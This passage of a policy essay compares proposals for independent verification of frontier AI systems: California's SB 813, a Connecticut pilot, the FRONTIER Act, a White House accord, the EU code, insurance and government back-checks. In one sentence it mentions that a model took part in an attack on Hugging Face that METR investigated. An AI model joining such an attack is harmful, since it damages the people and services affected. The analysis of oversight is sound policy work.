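Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The essay also says that California's SB 813 failed, but the bill has since become law in amended form. Limiting the pilot to five IVOs makes them easier for a small department to supervise, but it also makes approval scarce. If the pilot became permanent, the first five could be protected from competitors, much as NRSRO status protected the three large rating agencies.

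The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further than California. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. According to the essay, the developer would typically choose and pay the IVO under such schemes. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what their AI legislation will look like.

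President Trump opposes federal legislation and prefers a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that includes internal and external reviews, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

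On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Four weeks is little time to find a new auditor and negotiate access, so the companies will probably hire firms they already know.

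The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, it should have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The developer appoints the evaluators, but the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the law.

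| Measure | Who must have an outside audit | Who chooses and pays | Effect of the audit | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The developer | A court can take the audit into account | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that want certification | The developer, from up to five IVOs | Some help in court | Consumer-protection department |
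| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | IVO reports to federal overseers | The licensing authority |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The developer | None in law | No enforcement announced |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers that follow the code, with exceptions | The developer | Helps to show compliance | AI Office can test the model itself |

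### What an audit is worth in a California court

Under SB 813, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if the auditor followed a standard recognised under the law, according to the text on GovBuddy.

Read literally, the provision would let a developer cite an audit in its defence even if the auditor had found serious faults, because the wording refers to the fact of the audit and not to its result. The provision also does not require an IVO to carry out the audit, so an ordinary registered auditor might be enough if it follows a recognised standard.

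SB 813 therefore gives an audit some value apart from its accuracy, but probably not much. A bank that bought a AAA mortgage security automatically got a lower capital requirement, even if its supervisor doubted the grade. A court, by contrast, can ask whether the auditor did a good job. Lawyers for the injured person can seek the audit report, question the auditor and argue that nobody tested the feature that caused the harm. Even without SB 813, a developer accused of carelessness could probably have used an audit as evidence of care. The law firm on Mondaq considers the provision's exact meaning unclear, but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

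Earlier drafts offered developers much more. A March 2025 version gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another draft, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Both drafts attached a fixed legal benefit to a private certificate, much as the bank rules had done with ratings.

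Even the weaker provision could influence which auditor a developer hires. Suppose that a developer without an audit has a 40% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit. A favourable audit reduces the chance to 35%. An unfavourable one raises it to 60%, because the other side can use it to show that the company knew about the danger. If *f* is the chance that the auditor reports serious problems, the expected loss is

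$200m × [0.35 × (1 − *f*) + 0.60 × *f*] = $70m + $50m × *f*

The expected loss without an audit is $80 million, so the audit helps the developer only if *f* is below 20%. A lenient auditor that reports problems 5% of the time saves the developer $7.5 million before the fee, while a strict one that reports them 30% of the time costs it $5 million. The developer would hire the lenient auditor, and would rather have no audit than a strict one.

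The result changes if courts can tell the strict auditor from the lenient one. If a favourable report from the strict auditor reduced the chance of losing in court to 25%, the expected loss would be $71 million, slightly better than the $72.5 million with the lenient auditor. The strict auditor's reputation would then make it the better choice for the developer, as the gatekeeper theory predicts. The example also leaves out the main benefit of an honest audit, which is that the developer may fix the problem before it hurts anyone.

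SB 813 could also lead to circular reliance, with jurors trusting an audit because the state had approved the auditor, and the state relying on lawsuits to expose bad auditors. The law tries to prevent this by requiring the agency to state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria does not mean it endorses any AI system. S&P printed a similar warning on its ratings, and investors relied on them anyway. The agency does not have to publish its criteria until May 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts or the agency will behave.

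### Should private verifiers compete for clients?

The case for IVOs draws heavily on Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators, which would compete to work out how to test for those outcomes. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a version that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, according to a 2026 analysis by the California Assembly.

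Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep up with AI and that companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves. It favors having separate parties build AI, test it and set the standards. It expects developers to opt in because verification would earn them public trust and "legal clarity". Fathom takes no money from AI companies.

AI Frontiers objects that the developer would still choose and pay its own auditor. Competition makes assessors try harder to please whoever hires them, and a developer may prefer quick approval to a thorough test. The same problem arose in mortgage ratings, where issuers could take their business to another agency. It may be worse in AI, because only a few developers lead the field and each could provide a large share of an auditor's income.

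Supporters can reply that a verifier which passes dangerous systems will lose its licence. That depends on whether the government notices. Suppose a good verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 3% chance. If each verifier has five clients for three years, the chance that none has an accident is

good verifier: 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86%

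careless verifier: 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 63%

Most careless verifiers would therefore still have a clean record after three years. A government would do better to judge them by smaller incidents, which happen more often, or by repeating some of their tests. SB 53's high threshold for incident reports makes the first option difficult in California.

BSA, the software companies' trade association, opposed SB 813 on different grounds. It thought a state scheme was premature while AI auditing was still developing, and that the bill did not do enough to ensure that IVOs were competent. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding regulation, but the concern about competence is fair. Licensing a poor auditor could be worse than not licensing it, because the licence would give outsiders a reason to trust its work.

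Proposals for who sets the standards have also changed. In September, Newsom's executive order asked officials to consider having companies' safety documents verified against standards that an IVO considered adequate, which would have let the verifier approve the standards it used. In November, the officials recommended instead that the state set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations have no force unless the legislature adopts them.

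### Should the state assign the auditor?

The November report also suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers, according to CalMatters. Hadfield was one of the report's four outside advisers. Assigning auditors would fit with much of her proposal, since verifiers could still develop rival methods and compete for licences without competing for a developer's favour.

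The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them, although it combined random assignment with central payment and back-checks, so its results can't be attributed to assignment alone. Assignment would also address the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators, but only if audits were compulsory, because an auditor that a developer can turn away still has to stay on good terms with it.

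Coffee had two doubts about the Franken amendment that also apply here. Guaranteed work weakens the incentive to do it well, and the public may mistake assignment for endorsement. There may also be too few qualified auditors to assign. If only two organisations in the country can properly test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them by lottery will not make audits much more independent. An auditor may need months to learn how a company's systems work, so the state would have to assign it for several years or accept that much effort would be wasted.

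A developer might also object that an assigned auditor could pass the developer's secrets to a competitor. Strict confidentiality rules would help, and the state could let a developer reject an auditor for a specific conflict of interest but not choose the replacement.

### Where should the money come from?

A common fund like the one in Gujarat would break the link between a developer's payment and its auditor. If developers paid into it according to their revenue or the computing power they used, they would not save money by complaining about their auditors.

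California's November report proposes a narrower measure, a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This could still make auditors more independent, because testing AI takes a lot of computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

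A public computing service could let investigators run their analysis on somebody else's model, but they would still need the developer's cooperation because the model under investigation normally stays on the developer's computers. A 5% surcharge on audits would also raise only modest amounts. Developers would have to spend $8 million on audits to raise the $400,000 that one investigation used.

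A surcharge on audit fees adds more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one. A charge on developers' revenue would raise the same money without discouraging them from paying for more testing.

### Could insurers do the checking?

AI Frontiers' essay recommends making developers buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance raises *L* in the inequality *g* > *p* × *L*, which compares the gain from pleasing a client with the expected penalty for a bad approval. The penalty also depends less on anyone discovering a poor inspection, because the insurer must pay valid claims however carefully it inspected.

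The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses fire insurance to explain why an insurer might take more care than its customers. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner doesn't benefit from their safety and so may not spend enough on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits when any house on it is safer, so it has a reason to press every owner to reduce the risk.

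The main objection is that insurers may not understand what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. This objection applies mainly to insuring the thousands of businesses that use AI. An insurer with only a few developers as customers could make detailed inspections a condition of cover, though it would have to hire the same scarce experts as everybody else.

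A harder problem is that insurers cap their payouts. If better testing cut the annual chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would be worth $250 million a year to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion would save only $10 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to demand testing that cost more than that. Insurance should therefore work better for moderate harms than for the catastrophes that worry many supporters of AI audits.

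Investors could provide some of the additional cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds before licensing them. Investors would pay into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. The bond's price would give a public estimate of the danger.

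Both proposals assume that people with money at stake will look carefully. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had a great deal at stake in the mortgage securities they kept, but all three misjudged them. Investors in catastrophe bonds would have even less access to the facts, and might rely on a rating or an IVO's report.

### Should governments test the models themselves?

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and a law could give them access that a developer cannot withdraw. The European think tank interface wants EU countries to consider creating or expanding public testing bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. It also wants governments to use grants and competitions to build a market for private assessment. Such a market would make it harder for a developer to claim, as the EU code allows, that it had looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

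Trump has argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. The FAA shows that a public body can have the power to check a product but too few staff who understand it, and FAA managers sometimes overruled the staff who did.

A government with a small staff could instead back-check private auditors by repeating part of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. An agency could repeat a random sample of an IVO's tests on the same version of the model, and run a few that the IVO had not thought of. This would require far fewer experts than testing every model itself. The staff would also learn enough to recognise a poor audit, while regulators who only read reports may not.

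### How far are ratings and aircraft a guide to AI?

AI auditors have less settled standards than aircraft engineers, who can load a seat to the force set out in a rule and see whether it breaks. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), experts do not agree on which AI risks matter most or how they might arise, and it is "notoriously difficult" to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to accounting firms, but accountants have had detailed rules to check against for decades.

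This makes it risky to attach a large legal benefit to an AI audit, because an auditor could follow an official standard exactly and still miss the danger, much as Boeing complied with the rules on MCAS. It also supports allowing several methods, because a single compulsory test would give every auditor the same blind spots, and developers could design their models to pass it.

AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in 2012 and received it in 2017. If a developer makes important changes to its model at random times, averaging one every two months, the chance that the model stays the same throughout a three-month audit is exp(−3 ÷ 2), or about 22%. But slower development did not prevent the MAX crashes, because Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS.

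There are few competent AI assessors, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the field as "fragmented" and its work as largely ad hoc. Credit rating also depended on a few agencies, but they lacked independence more than expertise. With AI, strict rules against conflicts of interest could exclude some of the people who know enough to do the work, since many of them have worked for a developer. AB 1405 takes a moderate approach by imposing a 12-month gap rather than a permanent ban.

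AI audits are easier to check than credit ratings because their tests can be repeated. A second auditor with access to the same model can rerun a test within days and vary it to see whether the first result was a fluke, whereas nobody can rerun the housing market of 2007 to see whether a rating was sound. Repeating a test does require the developer to keep a copy of the version that the first auditor examined.

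AI models change quickly, so audits of them need a rule closer to the aviation reforms of 2020, which require manufacturers to report later changes to systems like MCAS. The rule could require AI developers to tell their auditor before they give a model a new tool, relax a safety filter or train it further. The auditor could then decide which tests to repeat. If developers decided which changes were important enough to report, an auditor might not learn of an important one, just as some FAA engineers never heard about the redesign of MCAS.
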